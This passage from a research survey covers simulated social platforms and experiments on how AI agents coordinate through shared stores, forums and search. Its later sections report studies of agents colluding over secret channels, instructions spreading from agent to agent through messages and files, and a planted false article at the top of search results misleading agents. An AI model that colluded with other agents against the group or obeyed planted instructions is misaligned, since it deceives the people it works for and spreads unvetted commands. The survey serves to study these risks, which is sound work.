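A copied public forum needs simulated users who post, argue and vote on their own, unlike the simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany, who wait for the agent's questions and answer them. Several research groups have built simulators in which language models play all the users of a social platform, usually to study how people spread rumours or change their opinions. Only the users are simulated; the platform is a small working service that stores posts and shows them to other accounts.

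### OASIS

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source simulator of X and Reddit that can hold up to a million users. Each user starts with a name, a self-description and, where available, some past posts.

Each time step represents three minutes. Every user has a probability of being active for each hour of the day, and the program uses these probabilities to draw the active users. An active user receives a selection of posts. The language model reads them together with the user's self-description and earlier actions, gives a reason, and picks from up to 21 actions, such as posting, commenting, liking, following, searching or doing nothing. The program then updates the database. If the user followed someone, that person's posts can now appear in the part of the feed reserved for followed accounts.

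In the X version, the feed combines posts from followed accounts, which the recommendation algorithm ranks by likes, with posts from strangers. The algorithm scores strangers' posts by multiplying three factors based on how recent the post is, how many followers its author has, and how closely it resembles the user's profile and recent posts. The recency factor starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the post ages. The follower factor is 1 for anyone with fewer than 1,000 followers and 2 for someone with a million. A newcomer can therefore reach a stranger without an invitation or a link by writing about subjects in the stranger's profile or recent posts.

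The largest run had 196 prominent accounts and a million ordinary ones, and used 24 high-end processors for up to a week. Each ordinary account had a 1% chance of being active in each of the 60 steps. At that rate, about 55% of them would never have done anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that some actions in OASIS do not involve a model. The number of users taking part in a discussion is much smaller than the number of accounts.

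### One ranking step

For the Reddit version, Yang and colleagues use a formula that Reddit has published. Each post gets a "hot score":

score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of likes and dislikes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed moment in December 2005. The sign is +1 if there are more likes than dislikes, −1 if there are fewer, and 0 if they are equal. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net likes to tie with one that is 12.5 hours newer.

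Suppose a user opens the feed at midnight after three posts on 1 October 2026.

| Post | Time (UTC) | Likes minus dislikes | Vote term | Time term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 08:00 | 100 | 2.00 | 14,595.86 | 14,597.86 |
| B | 23:00 | 10 | 1.00 | 14,597.06 | 14,598.06 |
| C | 23:30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Post B comes first, although A has ten times as many net likes. Post C is the newest but comes last by a wide margin, because a sign of 0 removes the time term from its score. One like would raise its score to 14,597.10, and one dislike would lower it to −14,597.10.

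On the real Reddit, a new post normally starts with its author's own upvote. A builder who copies Reddit's ranking formula without this automatic upvote gets a forum where new posts start at zero and are nearly invisible until someone upvotes them. If the feed shows only two posts and a new post ranks third, nobody sees it, even if it contains a solution that other agents need.

### Y Social

*Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator with a server that stores posts and follows, a service that runs the language models, and a client that controls the users. Each round represents an hour, and the client activates a share of the users that matches the hourly activity on Bluesky, a real platform similar to X.

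The client then prompts the model to choose an action for each active user. The paper describes this as the agent's choice, but the prompt says "Select a word randomly from the following list", so a user who has just seen an infuriating post is not meant to be more likely to comment than one who has seen nothing.

If the action is "read", the server shortlists posts and the client picks one at random. The model answers yes, no or neutral, which becomes a like, a dislike or no reaction. The client then prompts the model to decide whether to follow or unfollow the author. If the action is "comment", the model also receives some earlier posts in the thread before it writes.

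Users can also follow accounts that the server suggests, and the language model does not affect which one they follow. The server scores the candidates, for example by how many contacts they share with the user, and the client picks one at random, weighted by score. Another setting favours accounts that already have many contacts, so this formula could produce a network with a few very popular members regardless of what the language model does.

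Y Social has five ways to choose posts for the feed, from a random sample to a mix of popular recent posts by followed accounts and by strangers. The method can vary by user, so a researcher could give half the users a random feed and the other half a popularity-based one. In the example configuration, the feed stops recommending each post after 36 rounds, or a day and a half. Users can also search, but only for hashtags they have recently used, so searching rarely leads them to an unfamiliar subject.

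Rossetti and colleagues demonstrated the simulator with 1,000 users, adding ten a day for 100 days. Most posts received few comments, while some received hundreds. This shows that the simulator can produce viral posts, but the team did not compare its output with a real platform's.

### Concordia users on a Mastodon server

In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024), Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues connected simulated users to a real server running Mastodon, which Somulator and CyberX also used. They built the users with Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulating groups of people. Its central program, called the game master, decides what happens when a user attempts something. *Designing Reliable Experiments with Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2024), a guide to the library, explains that each user has a long-term memory of their background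 and a working memory that collects new observations.

In the combined system, Mastodon is an app on each simulated user's imaginary phone. The simulation runs in half-hour steps. Each user opens the app about five times a day at random times, and has an additional 15% chance of opening it in every step. The user reads the timeline and chooses an action, such as posting, replying or following, and the Mastodon server carries it out. A faster version leaves out the users' offline lives.

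The home timeline shows posts by followed accounts and posts those accounts have boosted, or shared with their own followers. The paper describes no algorithm that adds strangers' posts based on a user's interests. A newcomer without followers therefore doesn't appear on anyone's home timeline until someone boosts their post, whereas OASIS might show the same post to a stranger. This could determine whether agents find each other, even with the same users and posts in both systems.

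Real software also lets users do more than OASIS does. On Mastodon, users can change their display name and biography at any time. OASIS users set these details when they sign up, and none of the listed actions changes them. An OASIS user therefore could not edit their display name to leave the number 34 for a partner to find.

A simulated day with 20 users took less than two and a half hours and cost $10. With 100 users, it took about three hours. Puelma Touzel and colleagues used the system to simulate a fictional mayoral election. One manipulative user seemed to reduce the leading candidate's advantage among 20 users, but not among 100. They suggest a single manipulator has less effect in a larger group. The demonstration appears to include only one run for each condition and group size, so chance could also explain the difference.

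### Bots on Facebook's own code

In *WES*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) describe WW, a Facebook simulation in which bots use the real platform's code, hundreds of millions of lines of it, rather than a similar program. They call this approach web-enabled simulation. The bots have test accounts, privacy rules keep them away from real users, and an extra layer of software limits what each bot can do and see.

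In one use, a bot learns to act as a scammer and receives a reward for finding suitable victims, played by other bots. Engineers change the limits on the scammer to see which ones hinder it. In another, bots try to open each other's private photos. If a bot succeeds after a change to the code, the engineers have found a privacy bug. OASIS could not reveal such a bug because it would not contain the faulty code.

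Ahlgren and colleagues report that up to 25% of the most damaging bugs they analysed came from interactions between users. Single-user tests can easily miss these bugs. The original software therefore contains faults that someone building a copy would not know to include.

WW's bots call Facebook's internal functions directly, without loading web pages or using the app, so they skip any obstacle that exists only in the user interface. Engineers cannot always speed up the simulation, because faster bots can cause timing errors that would not otherwise happen.

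Only Facebook could build WW, because nobody else has the code or the infrastructure. Ahlgren and colleagues suggest that outside researchers build similar systems from open-source components. The Mastodon system is close to this, but like Somulator, it is only a substitute for Facebook or X.

Running the bots on Facebook's own code does not make them behave like people, so Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism", the use of the real platform, from "end user realism", the similarity between simulated and real users. The rest of this section is about end user realism.

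### Comparisons with real activity

Yang and colleagues tested OASIS on 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 people. They gave the simulated users the real people's profiles, follows and activity patterns, then compared the first 150 minutes of simulated and real spread. The average error was around 30%. The simulation showed no consistent bias in the number of people reached or in the greatest number at any one distance from the original post, but its chains of reposts were too short, with too many users reposting directly from the source. An experiment with these simulated users would probably underestimate how often information reaches agents through several others.

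Another test used simulated users to repeat an experiment, first run with people, in which comments started with one like, one dislike or no votes. After an initial like, simulated users rated comments much as people had. After an initial dislike, people tended to correct the score upwards, while simulated users more often added dislikes of their own.

The most thorough comparison is by Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They used Y Social to imitate the technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, and compared 30 simulated months with 30 real ones. The simulated users had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier items when they opened a thread. They chose an uncensored model because standard models tend to be too polite for a forum like Voat.

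The table shows averages per 30 days, except for the two rows on the top 1%, which are medians. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a text is toxic.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Share of threads started by the most active 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |
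| Share of connections held by the best-connected 1% | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| Connections with repeated interaction | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.161 | About 0.19 to 0.21 |

The numbers of users and threads match well, partly because Tomašević and colleagues set the population's growth and the users' activity using data from ten other months on the same forum. The simulation did worse at reproducing the shape of the network, which these settings did not directly fix. On Voat, a handful of people started almost a third of all threads. The simulation had no comparable group, probably in part because it limited each user to ten actions per activation. Simulated users also interacted repeatedly with the same people less often than real users did, possibly because they had no memory.

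Simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones on Voat, while simulated comments were too mild. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall averages looked fairly close, at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat. Toxicity also depended heavily on the characters assigned to the simulated users. In a shorter test, using neutral characters reduced it by 46.7%.

99.6% of the simulated topics had a counterpart on Voat, but the simulated users were sharing links from a list taken from Voat, and the standard for a match was loose. A topic about censorship on video platforms counted as a match for one about copyright and a trade agreement, with a similarity of 0.74 against a threshold of 0.50.

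Post length would be a poor test of Y Social, because its standard instructions limit every text to 200 characters. A match with real posts would mostly show that the researcher had chosen the right limit.

### Italian election tweets

Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, also used Y Social. They simulated 100 users whose political leanings, activity and toxicity came from tweets about Italy's 2022 election. They tested eight combinations of language model, starting network and feed, running each ten times for 21 simulated days.

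The study compared reply patterns by calculating how often supporters of each of four political groups replied to their own side, then correlating the four simulated percentages with the four real ones. With the smaller model, the median correlation was 0.85 when the feed favoured followed accounts and 0.6 when it was random. However, about 91% of the correlations across all the runs were not statistically significant. With only four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the test had little chance of detecting a real similarity.

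Group sizes might also produce a positive correlation. The right-wing coalition had the most supporters, so even if replies were random, its supporters would reply to each other more often than a small party's supporters would. A comparison with randomly assigned replies would show how much the language model adds.

Replies between opposing groups matched less well, with median correlations between 0.17 and 0.4. For toxicity, 97–98% of the correlations were not significant. The simulated users also varied less in tone than the real ones. Composta and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to the short runs and to starting networks that were either empty or fully connected. This is plausible, since users almost never unfollowed anyone in 21 days, but confirming it would require longer runs.

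The simulated opinions drifted towards neutral. In OASIS, by contrast, opinions became more extreme as users discussed whether a writer should take a career risk. OASIS instructed the users to start with cautious views and used another language model to judge whether their later answers were more extreme. Neither study compared its opinion changes with those of real people having the same discussion, so it is unclear which result is more realistic.

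*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) looks at Chirper, a social network whose members are all language models. As in human networks, most toxic content came from moderately toxic accounts, but toxic accounts were less likely to follow each other than in the human networks used for comparison. The simulated Voat lacked heavy posters, and the range of tone was narrower in the Italian study. Together, these results suggest that model-driven crowds tend to lack the extremes of human ones.

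### The critical review and the responses

Social scientists simulated populations long before language models existed, usually by giving each person simple rules. It was always difficult to show that such a model matched reality for the right reasons. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) review the newer simulations in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and conclude that most of the field has not solved this problem. Language models can make individual users more lifelike, but they make a simulation's results harder to explain or repeat. The published version of the paper is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

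Tomašević and colleagues accept the criticism and try to address it. They point out that most studies judge simulations by whether they seem believable and that nearly all report a single run, so they ran theirs 30 times. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) cites the review and, as its title says, calls for robustness checks before researchers make scientific claims. Such a check might repeat a simulation with another model or a reworded prompt. Y Social's instruction to choose actions randomly would be an obvious one to reword.

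The simulators' makers have a partial defence because they do not claim to replace evidence from real platforms. Rossetti and colleagues want to support research on real platforms with controlled experiments, and Puelma Touzel and colleagues say that simulations need additional theory and real-world evidence. This defence is reasonable when a simulation is used to find ideas to test elsewhere, but much weaker when it is the only evidence for a claim about people. Composta and colleagues consider current simulations far from ready to predict real interaction patterns quantitatively.

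### Background or object of study

In a closed range, a simulated crowd that only makes a forum look inhabited while researchers study other agents needs less realism than a crowd that is itself the object of study. Ahlgren and colleagues give an example from Facebook's Messenger, where bots that messaged each other regularly were enough to detect some bugs that reduced the number of messages sent, and the content of the conversations did not matter.

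For the ten agents with faulty data files, the crowd has to produce a realistic number of competing posts. If the forum is as busy as Voat's technology forum, about 19 new threads will appear each day. Under Y Social's 36-hour limit, a solution posted at nine on Monday morning will drop out of the feed at nine on Tuesday evening, so an agent that starts on Wednesday will have to search for it. The crowd's posting rate will affect how easily the agent finds the solution, but its political opinions are unlikely to.

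Voting and replying need more care. If simulated users follow an early dislike more readily than people do, one careless vote could push the solution out of view. They also shouldn't reply to everything, since the average thread on Voat received only slightly more than one comment. A builder can measure how the simulated users vote and reply before adding the agents under study, then run the experiment with two different groups of simulated users. If the agents coordinate equally often with both groups, the differences between the groups probably don't matter for that result.

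When a study is about the simulated users themselves, the data needed to validate them depends on what the study claims. Researchers need data from human voters to support a claim about human voters. They don't need human data for a claim about how AI agents behave on a forum, because the simulated users are already AI agents. It would be better to compare them with agents on a live platform such as Moltbook.

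*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) uses OASIS in this second way to study malicious agents that work together. It adds shared communication channels and a group memory because the standard version did not support coordination. Researchers can use such a study to see what agents do with a channel they are given, but not whether the agents would have found one themselves, since users in OASIS can only choose from a fixed list of actions. Testing that requires giving the agents under study real software, but a simulator can still supply the other users, as the combination of Concordia and Mastodon demonstrates.

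## Controlled experiments on coordination through shared services

In a controlled experiment, researchers run the same agents many times, change one thing about the channel and compare the results. Abrahamsson and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland did this with a channel far simpler than a forum.

### Four agents and a scratch store

Each run, which the Tampere team calls a world, has four agents and one store of named entries. Two agents each hold half of one calculation, and the other two have problems they can solve alone. The instructions describe the store as part of the agent's own workspace, meant to save it from repeating intermediate work. They never mention other agents, and they tell each agent to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting". The entries don't show who wrote them.

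The pair with digit sums 34 and 39 belonged to one of these worlds. All four of its agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and they finished in just under three minutes.

| Step | The two agents with half a calculation | The two agents with sequence problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both list the store and find it empty | Both list the store and find it empty |
| 1 | One saves 34 as "C_B", the other saves 39 as "C_A" | Both save a result as "eighth_term", so the second overwrites the first |
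| 2 | Both list the store again and see three names | Both read "eighth_term" and get 77 |
| 3 | Each reads the other's entry | Each submits its own answer, 52 or 77 |
| 4 | Both list the store once more | Finished |
| 5 | Both submit 1,326 | Finished |

Both agents learned the names "C_A" and "C_B" from the task, which gives the answer as C_A times C_B. Each therefore knew which name to look for, but not that another agent would supply the value.

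The team counted cross-agent access and joint success. Cross-agent access means that at least one of the four agents read an entry last written by another. Joint success means that the two agents that each had half of a calculation both submitted the right answer. In the main study, none of the 1,214 valid worlds without cross-agent access had joint success.

### Who writes, and who reads

The main study used 50 or 100 worlds for each of nine models. A second researcher, who had seen neither the original code nor its results, then made a new version (the rebuild) from a written description. The table gives counts out of the worlds that remained valid. A world became invalid if an agent with half a calculation twice gave a reply the program couldn't use, or if that agent's call to the model failed.

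| Model | An agent with half a calculation wrote | Cross-agent access | Joint success | Cross-agent access in the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | Only one valid world |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 |
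| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |

The models differed mostly in whether they wrote anything. Across both implementations, a listing showed an agent another agent's entry in 501 worlds, and in 493 of them at least one agent went on to read such an entry. More capable models did not coordinate more. OpenAI's smallest model wrote in every valid world, while Google's Pro model wrote in one of 50.

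### Removing the sharing, then the reminder

A follow-up experiment, also run in both implementations, gave each agent a private store with the same instructions and tools. For GPT-6 Astra, joint success fell from 49 of 50 worlds to none in the original environment, and from 47 of 50 to none in the rebuild. Agents used the private stores more than the shared one (6.2 operations per agent versus 5.0 in the original environment) because they kept looking for a value that never arrived. Private stores are a better control than removing the store, which would also change the instructions.

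The researchers then restored sharing and removed the reminder to look at the workspace again. In both implementations, the number of GPT-6 Astra worlds with cross-agent access dropped from all 50 to one. According to the step records, every agent with half a calculation listed the store at step 0, when it was still empty, and its partner typically wrote at step 1, so the agent usually had to list the store again to see what its partner had written. In the original environment, 99 of 100 agents did this after the partner had written when they had the reminder, and none did without it. Removing the reminder also reduced the number of worlds in which at least one of the pair wrote, from all 50 to 28.

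The reminder had less effect on other models. GPT-5.4 mini's cross-agent access fell from 33 of 50 worlds to 11 in the original environment but showed no clear change in the rebuild. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely wrote with or without the reminder.

In another condition, the researchers put each agent's half into the store before the run. All four models tested then found and used their partner's value. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had written nothing in 100 worlds of the main study, reached joint success in 50 of 50, so it could use another agent's work despite its earlier score of zero. A range builder could run the same check on a forum by seeding one useful post and counting how many agents use it.

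### Access, influence and intent

Cross-agent access shows that one agent read another's entry, and the private and seeded stores show that such entries changed what the readers submitted. Neither result establishes that an agent wrote an entry for others to read, and Abrahamsson and colleagues do not claim that one did.

They argue that their data count against such an intention, since agents wrote about as often in private stores as in shared ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent writing its first entry has the same instructions and an empty store in both conditions, and so cannot know whether anyone else will see the entry. An agent hoping for a reader would therefore also write equally often in both.

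The agents' recorded reasoning is more useful. In the main study, 381 agents held half a calculation and read another agent's entry, but only 21 mentioned another party, such as a "worker" who might have saved the value. Twenty of the 21 did so before seeing anyone else's entry, so the idea probably came from the task text. The other 360 seem to have treated "C_A" as a variable to look up. However, written reasoning can be incomplete, and the rebuild did not record any reasoning.

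Testing intent would require changing what the writer knows. For example, researchers could tell half the agents that nobody else can see the store and the rest that a colleague will read it later.

### What the rebuild revealed about the software

Before exchanging results, the two researchers sent each other hashes of their files, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. The precaution was imperfect because the original researcher had seen some early figures from the rebuild before running most of the main study. The follow-up experiment kept to the planned order. Both researchers also belonged to the same university group.

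In the rebuild's first phase, the second researcher wrote new instructions and tasks. GPT-6 Astra's cross-agent access fell to 41 of 50 worlds, and joint success fell to 13 of 50. The new wording may have contributed, but GPT-6 Astra also ran at a lower reasoning setting.

All 50 of Claude Haiku 4.5's worlds in that phase were invalid because of a formatting problem. Agents had to reply with a single block of structured text, but this model often put a sentence before it, and the program rejected 309 such replies. A more tolerant program that ignored text outside the outermost braces would have accepted 308 of them. When the model was run with that program and the original instructions, all its worlds were valid and had cross-agent access.

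The route to the model also mattered. The rebuild reached all its models through an intermediary, OpenRouter. There, GPT-5.4 often put several actions in one reply, which the program rejected, and 49 of its 50 worlds became invalid. GPT-5.4 never did this in the original environment. The researchers later sent the same 50 requests to GPT-5.4 mini through both OpenRouter and OpenAI's own service. OpenAI's service returned no replies with several actions, while OpenRouter returned seven, or eight when the request omitted one setting.

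Rejecting these replies also biased the results. In one condition, 87 of 173 rejected replies from GPT-5.4 mini began by writing to the store, so the program was removing agents just as they were about to leave something for a partner. Cross-agent access occurred in 6 of the 29 surviving worlds, compared with 33 of 50 in the original environment.

GPT-5 nano showed the opposite error, in which accidental access looked like coordination. In the rebuild's first phase, it had cross-agent access in 17 of 50 worlds, although its agents never listed the store. They used names such as "calc" and "temp", and in 61 of the 76 cross-agent reads, an agent read a name it had used earlier and got a value another agent had since stored there. Cross-agent access falls to two worlds if the count includes only reads of names the reader had not written itself, and joint success was zero. Two agents that both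 save "output.csv" in a shared folder would produce the same false signal.

### Agents that know about each other

Agents that know other agents are present can deliberately organise a shared store. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a list of their peers, a messaging tool and a shared text store. The agents' only task was a prompt to explore and play, and they remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. As an entry in the store aged, its letters and digits became more likely to be garbled, and the system deleted the entry after about 16 cycles.

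In all ten runs of 100 cycles, the agents kept themes going for longer than any single entry could last by reading old text and writing it again. In some runs they kept adding to a few long entries, while in others they wrote a new set each cycle, with the cycle number in the name. In two runs, the agents created 824 and 1,690 descriptive names and often never read the entries behind them. Names did not decay, so the list of names worked as a separate memory, much as folder names carried the messages on the Artifactory boards.

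The models also used the messaging tool differently. Gemini 3 Flash checked its inbox about a quarter of the time, compared with more than 80% for the Claude and Kimi models. A range that offered only direct messages might make Gemini look less cooperative than it is. Jones and Hauert did not run a version without decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the rewriting.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, measured whether communication helps agents solve problems. Identical agents shared a directory with a log that they could add to but not edit. Each agent claimed a numbered slot, declared an approach that nobody else had taken, and posted its findings with evidence. The researchers compared a team of k agents with the best of k agents working alone. They calculated the second figure from a pool of n solo trials with s successes:

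best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen trials failed. On one puzzle game from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 6 of 64 solo trials succeeded. The best of three solo trials would therefore succeed 25.9% of the time, while teams of three succeeded in 90% of their trials. Across all 25 games, teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five solo trials. It would take 33 independent agents to match the teams.

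The gain came from a handful of games because most were too hard for the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in either condition. It was also an effect of the whole protocol, including the rule that agents must try different approaches. Teams did worse than independent agents when each agent had only a small budget. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with less reliable feedback, pairs did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues conclude that agents need a way to check whether another agent's result is better than their own. On an emulated forum, a solution that readers can test may therefore spread better than advice they must take on trust.

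All the agents in a Tampere world run on the same model, which may make coordination easier. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired different models in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell the other which it is. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as natural. Most pairs earned less than they would have by showing the animal directly for a smaller but certain reward. In the Tampere tasks, the text supplied the names, so the agents never had to agree on a code.

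### Private channels and collusion

A message with a named recipient is better evidence of intent than an entry in a store. *Liar's Bar* is a card game in which players bluff, so showing a rival your hand is normally a bad move. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) examines 31 games in which two players had accepted the offer of a secret channel. The pairs exchanged 1,869 messages, about 60 per game. Nearly 80% revealed the sender's cards and 45% mentioned secrecy, so the players evidently meant the messages only for each other.

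*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were supposed to cooperate with the whole group. The agents scheduled meetings, divided up software tickets or arranged hospital transfers. In the control condition, all the agents used one public channel. In the test condition, two of them also had a private channel but were not instructed to favour each other.

The study measures collusion by what agents do as well as what they write. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have gained by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret.

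The pair's advantage rose with the private channel in 11 of the 19 models tested. On its own, this count is weak evidence of unprompted collusion, because it includes increases of any size and a fair coin would give 11 or more heads in 19 tosses about a third of the time. When the instructions told the pair to maximise their combined reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which is harder to explain by chance.

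A separate language model also rated the messages for signs of collusion. Its ratings rose by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 5 for only two models without the instruction, and for 15 with it. The two measures sometimes disagreed, so a range that records only messages would misjudge some pairs. Some gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious, and others planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions.

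Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the private channel adds capacity as well as secrecy. In one of their examples, two agents use it simply to avoid picking the same job. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone could read would separate the two effects.

### Instructions that spread

Other experiments track whether an instruction passes from agent to agent. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one a belief to spread by direct message, such as a devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI. Harmful beliefs spread less than harmless ones. Beliefs also spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which had to pass the message on.

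In a second set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation, keeping only their files. Agents passed the instruction on in 55% of later meetings if they had saved it in the file that loads automatically at the start of each session, but in only 17% if they had saved it in another file. In the latter case, they usually failed to pass it on because they never brought it up. As in the Tampere study, stored text had little effect unless something made the agent look at it again. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost entirely.

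The same team then built Clawstagram, a local copy of Moltbook, and tried to spread the instructions through posts. The method that had worked with direct messages failed there. Agents trusted posts less, and unrelated posts diluted the instructions, so even when one agent adopted them, its own posts didn't spread them further. The researchers achieved moderate spread, on one model, only by adding conventional malware that changed the agent's files directly.

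*AgentWorm* (2026) tests the real OpenClaw software over a simplified channel, and warns that other traffic, message limits and moderation would slow the spread on real platforms. Tests that use direct messages in a test range with little other traffic are therefore likely to give an upper estimate of how far an instruction would spread on a busy forum.

When instructions spread between agents through shared files, the spread seems to be limited mainly by how often agents encounter those files. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an assistant that read an affected file adopted its instructions 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Yet in groups of 30 agents, only about one more agent was affected every two time steps, because agents did not often come across such files.

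### From a store to a forum

The Tampere store makes contact unusually easy. Its listing shows a few names on one screen, and the task had already given the agents the names that mattered. In the original environment, 396 of 615 cross-agent reads used a name from the task text. On a forum, an agent would have to find a thread whose title another agent had made up. If search shows that thread to one agent in five, and 98% of those agents read it, about 80% of all agents would still lack the solution.

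Other results depend on how a service delivers messages. Without the reminder, GPT-6 Astra's agents failed because they did not check the store again. A chat server that pushes each new message to connected members might make checking again unnecessary, so the same model could appear cooperative in the chat but not in the store. The store also has no moderators, accounts or competing posts, so we can't use its results to predict how agents would respond to them.

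Small stores are still a cheap way to find out which models write, which instructions matter and whether the software is rejecting good replies. In the rebuild, model calls for the follow-up experiment's 800 worlds cost $43.60. A researcher could answer these questions in small stores first, then use the full range to study search, moderation and choice of service.

The private-store control also works for a forum. Each of the ten agents with faulty data files could get its own copy of the forum, with the same seeded posts and the same scripted replies from simulated users, so that only the other agents' posts would be missing. If the agents fix their files as often on separate copies as on a shared forum, they did not need each other's posts, however many they read. The replies need to be scripted because model-driven users would answer differently in each copy, making the comparison less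 clear.

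## Comparing copies with originals: search, public discovery and moderation

Whether anyone finds a forum post and how long it stays up depend on competing pages, incoming links and moderators, which the forum software does not include. Search, public discovery and moderation therefore each need to be compared separately with the original.

### Search

A public search engine fetches pages with a crawler, a program that follows links from pages it already knows. The engine adds each page to an index, a record of which pages contain which words. When someone types a query, the engine ranks the matching pages, for example by how well the words match and how many other sites link to the page. A searcher may not find a new forum post because no link leads the crawler to it, the crawler hasn't reached it yet, or hundreds of other pages rank above it.

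A search engine can take minutes to list a new page from a news site and weeks to list one from an obscure forum. Ten agents working on the public web for two hours are therefore unlikely to pass messages to one another through a search engine. The forum's own search box reads the forum's database, so it may find the same post within a minute. If a range's search engine indexed every page immediately, agents could use it to find each other's posts, which they rarely could on the public web.

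The size of the collection also affects ranking. Many self-hosted search programs use BM25, a formula that gives a page more points the more often it contains the query's words and counts rare words more heavily. In a common version, a word that appears on n of N pages has this weight:

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Among 15,476 pages, a word found on only one page has a weight of 9.24, and a word found on half of them 0.69. An agent that knows another agent's made-up page name can find the page easily, but one that searches for "construction wages" has to pick it out from every other page on the subject. A range with 50 pages may have only one on the subject, so even a vague query will find it.

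A builder can measure the search delay by posting a page that contains an invented word and searching for that word every minute until the page appears. The builder can test ranking by loading the same posts into the original software and the copy, running 100 queries that agents have typed, and comparing where the useful post ranks in each. Nobody can load the whole public web into a range, but a researcher can save the pages that a public engine returned for those queries and check whether the range's engine puts them in a similar order.

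### A false article in first place

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, used a search engine they fully controlled to study how much agents rely on the top result. They built four fictional worlds with 15,476 GPT-5-written articles on 77 websites, some reliable and others not. The agents could run a search, which returned ten results, or open an article, for up to 100 rounds. The researchers removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587.

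Each model answered every question ten times under each of two conditions. In the standard condition, results appeared in order of relevance. In the other, the engine added an article containing a detailed false answer to the top of the first search's results. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million, while the planted article gave $8.7 million and cited a study that did not exist.

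| Who answered | Correct, standard results | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People (50 questions from one world) | 98% | 93% |

The models searched only slightly more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with it and 6.45 without it. In one run, GPT-4o read only the planted article and gave its false figure, $8.7 million, with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes opened several accurate articles and still gave the false figure.

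The experiment does not isolate the effect of rank, because the standard condition leaves out the planted article. Some of the drop may have occurred because the article was available and especially persuasive, and Shah and Ozgur did not test it in fifth or tenth place. The six models are also older than those in the 2026 incidents. Still, the results suggest a risk for range builders: if a small collection puts one agent's post at the top of every search, other agents may adopt its contents more readily than they would on a crowded site.

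The benchmark reproduces web search's ranking but not its crawling or indexing delay, since the articles are in the index from the start. It also returns the same list every time for the same query, which makes runs easy to compare but is unlike a public engine, whose results change from day to day. A range could use the same method to fill the gap in evidence about rank by keeping a useful post's text fixed and moving the post between first, fifth and tenth place.

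### Public discovery

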